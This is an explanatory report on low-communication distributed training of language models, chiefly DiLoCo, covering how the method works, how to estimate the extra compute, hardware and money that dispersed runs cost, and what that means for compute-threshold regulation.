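# The extra cost of low-communication AI training, and which actors can pay it

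## Training in one cluster and across distant sites

Developers usually train a large AI model in a single cluster, which is a group of thousands of specialised chips in one place, connected by very fast links. Low-communication training methods train one model across several distant sites connected by slower links. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Part of the motive is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to secure at one location.

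A colocated run trains a model in one cluster, which is the usual arrangement. A dispersed run uses several sites, connected by anything from private fibre to household internet. Dispersal makes training less efficient. The model may learn less from each operation when sites exchange updates rarely (the learning penalty), chips may sit idle while data crosses the network (the idle penalty), and a small site may be unable to hold a model of the best size for the budget (the size penalty). The cost multiplier, which combines these penalties, is the resources a dispersed run needs divided by the resources a colocated run needs for a model of the same quality. It can be measured in compute, hardware, time or money, and its value depends on which is used.

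### What happens in a training step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The loss measures the model's remaining error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, averaged over many tokens, and it never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 2.09 for a 10-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in eight for the right token.

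Each training step starts with a batch of text, often millions of tokens. The chips run the batch through the model and compute the loss (the forward pass). They then work backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters a little to lower the loss. AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, uses running averages of recent gradients, which smooths out the noise of single batches. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 of these steps to train.

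### Why ordinary training needs fast links

One chip would take far too long to process the whole batch, so developers divide it. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a replica, a full copy of the model, and compute a gradient from their own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same average to every replica. This keeps the replicas identical and gives the same result as one machine processing the whole batch, so dividing the batch does not impair learning. But the groups have to exchange gradients at every step. If they skipped even one exchange, their parameters would differ, and they would compute the next gradients on slightly different models.

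The message is also large, because a gradient contains one number per parameter. For a 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, that makes 160 gigabits. The usual averaging procedure, all-reduce, requires at least one participant to send and receive

$$2N\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

numbers, where N is the number of parameters and R the number of participants. With two participants that is one full gradient, and with many it approaches two. Charles and colleagues estimate 0.8 seconds of computing per step for a model of this size, so moving the data in the same time takes a link of 200 to 400 gigabits a second. Their simulation gives figures of the same order: 105 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half of the time, and 222 to keep them computing 95% of the time. For a model like DeepSeek v3 the second figure rises to 687.

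Datacentre networks are fast enough for plain data parallelism, but household connections are far too slow. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek v3 this way over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange of gradients, at 32 bits per number, would take about eight days.

Bandwidth is the main difficulty, but there are two others. Signals in fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light, and each connection along the way adds delay, as Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, in the AI-policy publication Transformer. And since all replicas must take part in every step, one slow or broken machine can hold up the entire run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) regard this as the chief bottleneck of training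 at very large scale, even inside a datacentre.

### DiLoCo in five steps

With DiLoCo, sites exchange updates infrequently. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and share only model updates. Let M be the number of replicas, one per site, and let H be the synchronisation interval, which is the number of training steps between exchanges. One round works as follows.

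1. Every site takes a copy of the same starting parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its replica for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimiser (AdamW) and no contact with the other sites. Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The difference sums up H steps of learning in a single set of numbers.
4. The sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M. Only here does anything cross the slow links.
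5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. The result is the starting point for the next round.

The choice of outer optimiser matters. If it only subtracted Δ from θ, the fifth step would average the replicas' parameters. Douillard and colleagues got clearly better models with Nesterov momentum, which carries over the direction of earlier rounds and takes larger steps where successive rounds agree. Setting H to 1, with plain gradient descent inside each site, makes the method equivalent to data-parallel training. The 2023 experiments mostly used H = 500, while Charles and colleagues used 30 for most of theirs.

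Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but the link speed needed to keep a site's chips busy falls by less, because the basic method sends the whole update in one burst at the end of each round. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, the 10-billion-parameter model needs 23 gigabits a second at H = 100 to keep its chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 222 for data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends the model in fragments at staggered times while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also removes the need for sites to wait for one another.

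The weakness is in the second step, which uses the averaged difference in place of a true gradient. The replicas drift apart during the H steps because each fits its own data, and Charles and colleagues point out that the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function. The mathematics of ordinary training therefore does not carry over, and the learning penalty, which depends on M, H and model size, has to be measured by experiment. Every site must also hold a complete replica and train it at a reasonable speed, so DiLoCo reduces the demands on the links between sites but leaves the demands inside each site much the same.

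With DisTrO-type optimisers, a line of work from the company Nous Research, replicas still exchange data at every step but send less each time. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) cut the traffic for a model of about 1 billion parameters from 2,417 megabytes per step to between 3 and 110 by sending only the largest components of a running average of each replica's gradients.

### Three kinds of dispersed run

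People use "distributed" and "decentralised" loosely for any training outside a single cluster. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training distributed when one organisation coordinates several datacentres, and decentralised when a community contributes the chips without a central coordinator. That distinction is sensible for accountability, but cost depends more on the speed of the links and the size of the sites than on who is in charge. It therefore makes sense to distinguish three kinds of run by link speed and site size.

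The largest setups link a few large datacentres by fibre, normally under a single owner. Google and OpenAI have already trained models this way, including Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5, though neither company has published the distances between sites. Epoch AI describes the idea as splitting a 10-gigawatt run into ten one-gigawatt blocks. An owner this large can solve much of the bandwidth problem by spending more on networks, so the extra cost is largely network spending. Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacentres, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer.

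Medium-sized sites on ordinary internet connections have perhaps dozens or thousands of good chips each, with fast links among them but only a few gigabits a second to the outside. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) calls this bandwidth relatively achievable with existing connections between datacentres, and a company much smaller than Google could rent similar links. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on contributed machines on several continents. DiLoCo suits this middle group best, since each site can hold a full replica of the model and only the connections between sites are poor.

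Volunteers with one or a few chips at home have both slow connections and little memory. Epoch AI calculates that the largest model they can train by plain data parallelism has about 600 million parameters, if each exchange must finish within ten minutes at 60 megabits a second. A consumer graphics card also cannot hold a replica of a large model. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model's layers between machines so that none has to hold the whole model, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network. But intermediate results must then constantly cross the slow links, so Pluralis compresses them by up to a factor of 100.

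A rule of thumb from Charles and colleagues shows how much the three groups differ. In their model of training time, exchanges between sites take no longer in total than exchanges within sites if H is at least the internal network's speed divided by the speed of the link between sites. The table applies this rule with an internal speed of 400 gigabits a second. Its first row uses their medium and fast cases for links between datacentres, but private fibre can be faster.

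| Kind of run | Link between sites | Time to send 160 gigabits (10 billion parameters) | H that satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large datacentres on fibre | 100–400 Gbit/s | 0.4–1.6 seconds | 1–4 |
| Medium sites on ordinary internet | 2–5 Gbit/s | 32–80 seconds | 80–200 |
| Home volunteers | 0.06 Gbit/s | about 44 minutes | about 6,700 |

The middle row falls well within the range that researchers have tried, but the last row is beyond it, because Douillard and colleagues stopped at H = 2,000, on a model of 150 million parameters. A home computer with a single chip has no internal network to compare with, so the figure for volunteers is only a reference point, but it shows why volunteers need heavy compression as well as rare exchanges.

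### Scaling laws and the size of a run

To compare two runs one needs a measure of their size. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes 4 more.

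The same study established scaling laws, under which a language model's loss falls along a smooth power law as parameters, data and compute grow. Some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else limits the model. Researchers can therefore use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. They can also estimate how many times more compute method B needs to reach the same loss as method A.

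A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split and described the loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their results. Since C ≈ 6ND, shrinking one term at a fixed compute budget makes the other grow, and the compute-optimal point is where their sum is smallest.

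Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made shorter training look worse than it is. They tested their finding with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute, across a wide range of tasks.

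The ratio of 20 is still the standard reference point, though many developers deliberately exceed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. A developer who wanted a small model anyway therefore loses less from the size penalty when its sites cannot hold a large one.

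Putting D = 20N into the compute rule gives C ≈ 120N². A compute-optimal run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore trains a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute makes the model and the message between sites only ten times larger, but every site in a DiLoCo run has to hold that larger model.

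### Why the cost matters to policy

Those two run sizes are also legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Such rules are easier to enforce when runs above the threshold need large, visible clusters with few owners. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own datacentres capable of delivering the compute for frontier models, even across several locations, which keeps the list of firms to monitor short. Spreading runs across those companies' datacentres would barely change the list, but spreading them among many small owners could make it much longer. At the end of 2025,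 however, Epoch AI put the largest models trained over the internet at about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. How long that gap lasts depends partly on the cost multiplier. Regulators can go on using ownership of large clusters as a guide to who can train a model above a threshold if a dispersed run costs many times more than a colocated one, but it becomes a poor guide if the dispersed run costs only slightly more.

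## How the extra cost of a dispersed run is measured

Published claims about the cost multiplier can differ widely and still be true, because researchers hold different things equal when they compare runs. Douillard and colleagues report that DiLoCo with eight replicas performs as well as fully synchronous training, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports comparable performance for the newer version. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) treats efficiency as a product of separate factors and estimates that dispersed training over links of 100 megabits a second costs about three times as much as centralised training.

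### The multiplier as a product of penalties

Let C₀ be the compute a colocated run needs to reach a target loss with the best split between model size and data. The three penalties are easiest to add one at a time.

If the sites cannot hold a model of the best size, the developer has to train a smaller one on more data. Let C₁ be the compute that a colocated run would need to reach the target with this smaller model. The size penalty is C₁/C₀, and it equals 1 if the best model fits. Now suppose that the developer trains the same smaller model at several sites, with rare or compressed exchanges, and needs compute C₂ to reach the target. The learning penalty is C₂/C₁. Lastly, let u₀ and u_d be the shares of time that chips spend on useful work in the colocated and the dispersed run. The idle penalty is u₀/u_d. If both runs use the same type of chip, the multiplier in chip-hours is

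$$K_{\text{hardware}} = \underbrace{\frac{C_2}{C_1}}_{\text{learning}} \times \underbrace{\frac{u_0}{u_d}}_{\text{idle}} \times \underbrace{\frac{C_1}{C_0}}_{\text{size}}$$

C₁ cancels, so the product is exact if researchers measure each penalty with the others in place. In practice, they measure the penalties in separate experiments, often on models of different sizes. The product is then approximate, because the penalties can affect each other. The learning penalty tends to be larger for smaller models, so a site that forces the developer to train a small model raises the learning penalty as well as the penalty for model size.

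The price of a chip-hour turns hardware into money:

$$K_{\text{money}} = K_{\text{hardware}} \times \frac{p_d}{p_0}$$

Here p_d and p₀ are the full prices of one chip-hour in the dispersed and colocated runs, including each chip's share of the network, electricity and staff. If the sites use slower chips, p_d and p₀ must be prices per unit of work instead.

The idle penalty is a ratio because colocated chips also lose time. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, built a system that trains one model on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. In one test with H = 100, exchanging the model and saving copies of it took 32% of each round. Compared with chips that never wait, that is an idle penalty of 1/0.68, or about 1.47. But chips in a very large cluster fail constantly. In the Decoupled DiLoCo simulations, a single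 group of 1.2 million chips does useful work only 58% of the time, while the same chips split into eight independent groups do useful work 88% of the time. Counting failures alone, the idle penalty would be 0.58/0.88, or about 0.66, so splitting the run would save hardware.

### More chips or more time

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, so a multiplier in chip-hours does not by itself determine how long a run takes. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can use twice as many chips for the same time, the same number of chips for twice as long, or about 1.4 times as many chips for about 1.4 times as long. "It needs twice the hardware" and "it takes twice as long" may therefore describe the same penalty, in which case multiplying the two figures would count it twice.

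Using more chips and running for longer differ a little in their effect on learning. Extra chips shorten a run only if each step contains enough work to divide among them, which usually means larger batches or more replicas. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary training rises quickly when the batch grows too large, while DiLoCo tolerates large batches much better, which helps a dispersed run use more chips. However, more replicas make the model worse. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.323 with two replicas and 2.351 with eight. A longer run avoids that problem, but the developer gets the model later.

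### What a comparison holds equal

Most studies of the learning penalty compare runs at equal tokens. Charles and colleagues, for example, used the same model size and the same amount of text for both methods. Compute is then also equal under the rule C ≈ 6ND, and any harm to learning appears as a higher loss. This comparison isolates the learning penalty but leaves out training time. A run can reach the same loss as ordinary training on the same number of tokens and still take three times as long.

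Even training both runs on the same number of tokens does not guarantee a fair comparison. The developers of Photon, another system for training at distant sites, reported that it beat a centralised baseline. Palanciyan and colleagues point out that Photon took about eight times as many optimiser steps as the baseline on the same number of tokens, with smaller local batches and higher learning rates. Its advantage may have come from those settings, which a colocated run could also use. When Palanciyan and colleagues matched tokens, steps and batch size, the colocated run reached a perplexity of 28.2 and the two-site run reached 37.5. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The colocated run took 5 hours 41 minutes, and the two-site run took 19 hours 48 minutes, or 3.5 times as long. The true multiplier could be higher than 3.5, because the two-site run also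 produced a worse model, or lower, because one of its two sites had slower chips.

Comparisons at equal calendar time allow the dispersed run to use more hardware. The original DiLoCo experiments show how much then depends on the baseline. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters in several ways:

| Run | Time | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
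| Ordinary training, batch 8 times as large, fast links | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo easily beats the plain baseline in the same time, but uses eight times the compute. It also beats the larger-batch run, which used the same time and compute, and the claim that DiLoCo performs as well as synchronous training is based on this comparison. However, Charles and colleagues later showed that such a large batch makes ordinary training perform worse. With the normal batch and eight times as many steps, ordinary training produced the best model of all from the same compute.

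The multiplier depends on how much compute the best colocated run needs to reach DiLoCo's perplexity of 15.02. Interpolating between the two ordinary runs with the normal batch gives roughly five times the plain baseline's compute. DiLoCo used eight times, so its learning penalty was about 1.5. This estimate is crude because it relies on only two runs of a very small model, but it comes from the same experiment as the claim of no loss.

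Other studies hold the chips equal and measure how long each method takes. *GeoMesh* (2026) used four types of graphics chip on a simulated wide-area network. It set budgets in both tokens and hours, allowing 15 hours for a model of 150 million parameters and 50 hours for one of 500 million. It reports the time to reach a target perplexity, the final perplexity and the share of time that chips stood idle. With equal chips, the time to reach the target directly measures chip-hours at equal quality, including both the learning and idle penalties. The ratio of the two methods' times is the multiplier if the baseline is a colocated run.

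Many papers compare a low-communication method with ordinary training over the same slow link rather than with a colocated run, and overlooking this is the most common mistake in reading the literature. The comparison helps someone who already owns distant sites choose a method. It does not measure the extra cost of dispersal, because nobody with a fast cluster would run ordinary training over a slow link.

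The formulas that Charles and colleagues use for idealised training times show how large the difference can be. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and needs 0.8 seconds of computing per step, with a link of 10 gigabits a second between sites and a network of 400 gigabits a second within them. Ordinary training has to move up to 320 gigabits at every step. This takes 32 seconds over the link between sites, so a step lasts 32.8 seconds. In a single cluster the same exchange takes 0.8 seconds, so a step lasts 1.6 seconds. DiLoCo with H = 100 takes the same 1.6 seconds plus a hundredth of the 32-second exchange, or 1.92 seconds per step. It is therefore 17 times faster than ordinary training over the same link but 20% slower than a colocated run, and only the 20% slowdown belongs in the multiplier.

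In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) used measurements of real networks to simulate 64 graphics chips in eight regions of the world, and divided a model of 1.3 billion parameters among them. Their system ran 3.8 to 4.8 times faster than existing software on the same network, but 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than existing software in a datacentre. Because their method changes where each calculation takes place but not its result, the learning penalty is exactly 1 and the whole slowdown is an idle penalty.

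Later papers often compare one low-communication method with another. *NoLoCo* (2025) reports reaching a target perplexity nearly four times faster than DiLoCo on consumer-grade connections. *HALoS* (2025) measures the time and tokens to reach equal loss, but only against DiLoCo and a related method. These results show that the multiplier is falling, but not how large it still is.

### From a loss gap to extra compute

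Experiments that train an ordinary run and a dispersed run on equal tokens produce two losses, but the multiplier is a ratio of compute. Researchers therefore fit a curve of loss against compute for ordinary training and use it to estimate how much compute ordinary training would need to reach the dispersed run's loss. The multiplier is the compute the dispersed run used divided by that estimate. Outside dispersed training, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) uses the inverse of this ratio to rate a change in model design.

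Charles and colleagues trained a model of 2.4 billion parameters on 48 billion tokens. The loss was 2.326 with ordinary training and 2.351 with eight replicas, a gap of 1.1%. They also found that the loss of ordinary training falls in proportion to N to the power of −0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so compute rises with the square of N. The extra compute is therefore

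$$\frac{C_{\text{dispersed}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}} = \left(\frac{2.351}{2.326}\right)^{2/0.0953} \approx 1.0107^{21} \approx 1.25$$

The eight-replica run used about 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and ordinary training could have reached the same loss with about 5.5 × 10²⁰, so the learning penalty is 25%. Another way to measure the penalty is to calculate how much more compute eight replicas would need to match the ordinarily trained model's loss of 2.326. This gives 23%, because loss falls slightly faster with model size for eight replicas (with an exponent of −0.1018) than for ordinary training.

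With an exponent of 21, loss falls so slowly with compute that closing a 1% gap in loss takes about 23% more compute. A run described as "within 1% of the baseline" can therefore have a sizeable learning penalty. Benchmark scores are often too noisy to reveal such a difference, so "comparable" scores do not rule out a sizeable penalty either.

The result also depends on which colocated method is the baseline. Charles and colleagues tried DiLoCo with a single replica, which a developer can run in one cluster. This saves no communication, but the second optimiser still improves the model, and the loss fell to 2.317. Against this stronger baseline, the penalty for eight replicas is about 35% instead of 25%. The stronger baseline is better in principle, because a developer with a single cluster can use the best method available there, but most published comparisons use ordinary training.

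A larger uncertainty comes from the shape of the curve. The power law above has no floor, so it implies that the loss approaches zero as models grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues' law has a floor, the irreducible loss E. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the Hoffmann fit from 240 data points recovered from a published figure. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. Their corrected law has the same form, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

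It implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit's constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice on model size and data was robust.

Readers can repeat the conversion by keeping 20 tokens per parameter and calculating how far compute must fall for the loss to rise by 0.025. The table gives the results for the example above, for the 10-billion-parameter run with four replicas, and for a hypothetical run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same small gap. The middle column uses the original fit's unrounded constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered.

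| Run | Loss gap | No floor | Floor of 1.69 (original fit) | Floor of 1.82 (corrected fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion parameters, 8 replicas | 0.025 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 10 billion parameters, 4 replicas | 0.006 | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 290 billion parameters, hypothetical | 0.006 | 9% | 30% | 41% |

The choice of law hardly matters for the smallest model, because both types of curve are about equally steep there, but their slopes differ more as models grow. Under the corrected law, only about 0.52 of the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss lies above the floor. This part shrinks as compute increases, so the curve flattens and closing a given gap takes a growing share of the compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that, in the limit, the floor accounts for practically all of the loss and every way of training looks equally good. A tiny gap could then represent an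 enormous amount of compute.

A law with a floor fits the measurements better, so its figures are safer to use for large runs. The power law of Charles and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.02 for ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but the run reached 2.09. They describe their predictions as accurate to within a few percentage points. That is true, but by the conversion above, this 3.5% error corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Part of the error may come from the settings of the largest runs, which they predicted from smaller models instead of tuning directly. The corrected law predicts 2.13, which is too high, but it was fitted to other models and other text.

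*GeoMesh* ran each configuration only once because of the cost, and cites Charles and colleagues as having done the same. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of a gap as small as 0.006 is due to chance. The standard law also assumes that the model sees every token once, but developers often repeat data because good text is scarce, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. A dispersed run that has to repeat text to make up for its penalties will need more extra compute than the conversion suggests.

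### An invented run, from compute to money

This example is invented, and all its factors except the size penalty are only illustrative. A developer wants a model as good as a colocated run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce. That run would train 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips for 30 days, with the chips doing useful work 90% of the time. The developer instead has eight sites, none of which can train a model larger than 46 billion parameters. Under the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of that size needs about 4.7 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, which takes 30% more compute.

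| Stage | Factor | Chip-hours so far |
|---|---|---|
| Colocated run | 1.00 | 720,000 |
| Size penalty: 46 billion parameters instead of 91 billion | 1.30 | 936,000 |
| Learning penalty: eight replicas with rare exchanges | 1.25 | 1,170,000 |
| Idle penalty: useful work 75% of the time instead of 90% | 1.20 | 1,404,000 |

The multiplier is about 1.6 in compute (1.30 × 1.25) and 1.95 in hardware. If each chip-hour costs 10% more than in a single cluster, because of smaller contracts and extra network charges, the multiplier in money is about 2.1. If the run instead uses spare chips at a 30% discount, the multiplier in money falls to about 1.4, although the run uses the same amount of hardware.

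With 1,000 chips in total, the dispersed run takes 58 days instead of 30. With 1,400 chips it takes about 42 days, and to finish in 30 days the developer needs 1,950. These figures assume that the extra chips go to the existing eight sites. Adding new sites instead would increase the number of replicas and therefore the learning penalty, so 1,950 chips would not be quite enough to finish in 30 days.

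## What is lost when sites synchronise rarely

The learning penalty of a DiLoCo run depends mainly on the number of replicas (M), the number of steps between exchanges (H) and the size of the model. With up to eight replicas the penalty is usually modest, and it shrinks as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. Experiments from 2026 with dozens of replicas found much larger penalties than the standard scaling law for DiLoCo predicts. However, these experiments used only small models, and the difference was partly due to the optimiser.

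### Why averaging loses progress

Replicas begin each round with identical parameters and then train on different text. If one of eight replicas happens to train on many chemistry articles, its parameters change to predict such articles better. If the other seven don't make this change, averaging keeps only an eighth of it. Averaging fully preserves changes that all the replicas share. The outer optimiser can take a larger step in the direction of the average change, but this also amplifies any noise left in the average.

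*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares this step to model merging, in which developers fine-tune copies of a model for different tasks and then combine them into one. The merged model is often worse at each task than the copy specialised for it, because the copies' changes conflict. These conflicts get worse with more copies and longer separate training, which correspond to a larger M and H.

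Besides drifting apart, replicas lose progress because their gradients are noisier. They divide the batch among them, so each computes its gradient from less text. In ordinary training, the chips average their gradients first, which cancels much of the noise, and AdamW then turns the average into a step. In DiLoCo, each replica applies AdamW to its own noisy gradient, and the replicas average the results afterwards. The order matters because AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. With plain gradient descent, a single step would be the same in either order.

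As a simplified example, suppose that a parameter's true gradient is 1 and that the noise in the full-batch gradient also has a typical size of 1. AdamW divides the gradient by about √(1 + 1) = 1.4, so the average step is 0.7 times the learning rate. If the batch is split equally among 64 replicas, the noise in each replica's gradient is √64 = 8 times as large. AdamW then divides by √(1 + 64) ≈ 8.1, and the average step shrinks to 0.12 times the learning rate. Averaging the 64 steps removes much of the noise but does not make the step longer. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter steps overall, but some parameters have noisier gradients than others, so no single rate is right for all of them.

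Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a model of 178 million parameters and averaged the replicas after every step (H = 1), so they had no time to drift apart. With AdamW, the loss rose from 2.880 in ordinary training to 3.157 with 64 replicas. With averaging every 30 steps (H = 30), it reached 3.208, so most of the increase was already present at H = 1. The two tests used different outer optimisers, which makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the number of replicas matters more than the interval.

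The noise that survives averaging is also largest in directions where the loss curves sharply, so small errors there raise the loss a great deal. With eight replicas, Belilovsky and colleagues found that the loss curved 86 to 170 times as sharply along the noisiest direction of an AdamW replica's update as along a random direction. With 64 replicas, it curved 460 to 730 times as sharply. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reports a related result for a simpler method that uses plain gradient descent throughout, where several replicas produce more noise than one at the same total batch size.

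### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. By default they used eight replicas and H = 500, and started from a model that had already trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 of the 88,000 steps. Starting from scratch raised the perplexity by only about 0.1. Dividing the text among the replicas by kind rather than at random also made little difference to the final model, which matters for sites that hold different data.

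These experiments went up to 64 replicas. Douillard and colleagues saw no significant degradation from adding replicas, but the later gains were small for the compute used. With text divided at random, perplexity improved from 16.23 with one replica to 15.08 with eight and 14.95 with 64. Every replica took the same number of steps, so going from eight replicas to 64 multiplied the compute by about eight and improved perplexity by only 0.13. Ordinary training reached 14.72 with eight times the baseline's steps. The 64-replica run used roughly six to eight times as much compute as that, depending on how one counts the shared first phase, and still produced a worse model. By this measure, its learning penalty was at least six.

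The comparison across model sizes has the same problem, because the baseline used only about an eighth of the compute. Training with eight replicas improved perplexity by 4.3% at 60 million parameters and by about 7.5% at 150 and 400 million.

OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version that Prime Intellect released in 2024, scaled the method to 1.1 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues cite both it and the original study as evidence that DiLoCo matches or beats data-parallel training on benchmarks at moderate scale. They ran their own study because neither project had established what happens with larger models.

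### From 35 million to 10 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary training and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas, synchronising every 30 steps (H = 30). For each combination they searched for the best learning rate and batch size, and for DiLoCo also the best outer learning rate. They widened each search until the best value no longer lay at its edge. This makes the comparison unusually fair, since both methods ran at their best settings. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller runs.

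The table gives the increase in loss relative to ordinary training and the equivalent extra compute, calculated from the simple power law for ordinary training.

| Parameters | Loss gap, 4 replicas | Extra compute | Loss gap, 8 replicas | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 51% | 3.9% | 123% |
| 180 million | 1.1% | 25% | 2.3% | 62% |
| 550 million | 0.8% | 17% | 1.7% | 42% |
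| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 11% | 1.3% | 32% |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 6% | 1.1% | 25% |
| 4 billion | 0.3% | 6% | not run | – |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 6% | not run | – |

The penalty was even smaller with two replicas, which did 0.7% worse than ordinary training at 35 million parameters but slightly better from 2.4 billion upwards, because the outer optimiser's benefit outweighed the harm from averaging.

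With four replicas, the gap stops shrinking at the largest model sizes. It is 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues print 0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter run, but the losses beside it (2.230 and 2.224) give 0.27%. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the same percentage gap means a larger penalty for a larger model, and the penalty for four replicas rises from about 7% at 2.4 billion parameters to 11% at 10 billion.

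It is unclear from the two largest runs whether the gap has really stopped shrinking. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings in two ways. For a single replica at 10 billion parameters, switching from one to the other changed the loss from 2.103 to 2.086. That difference is nearly three times the four-replica gap of 0.006, so slightly poor settings for either training method could have created the gap or hidden a larger one. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, the stronger baseline, four replicas needed about 11% more compute at both sizes, even under the simple power law.

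Nobody has published an equally careful comparison of loss for eight replicas above 2.4 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* comes closest. Its eight replicas matched ordinary training on benchmark scores at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, but those scores are a less sensitive measure than loss.

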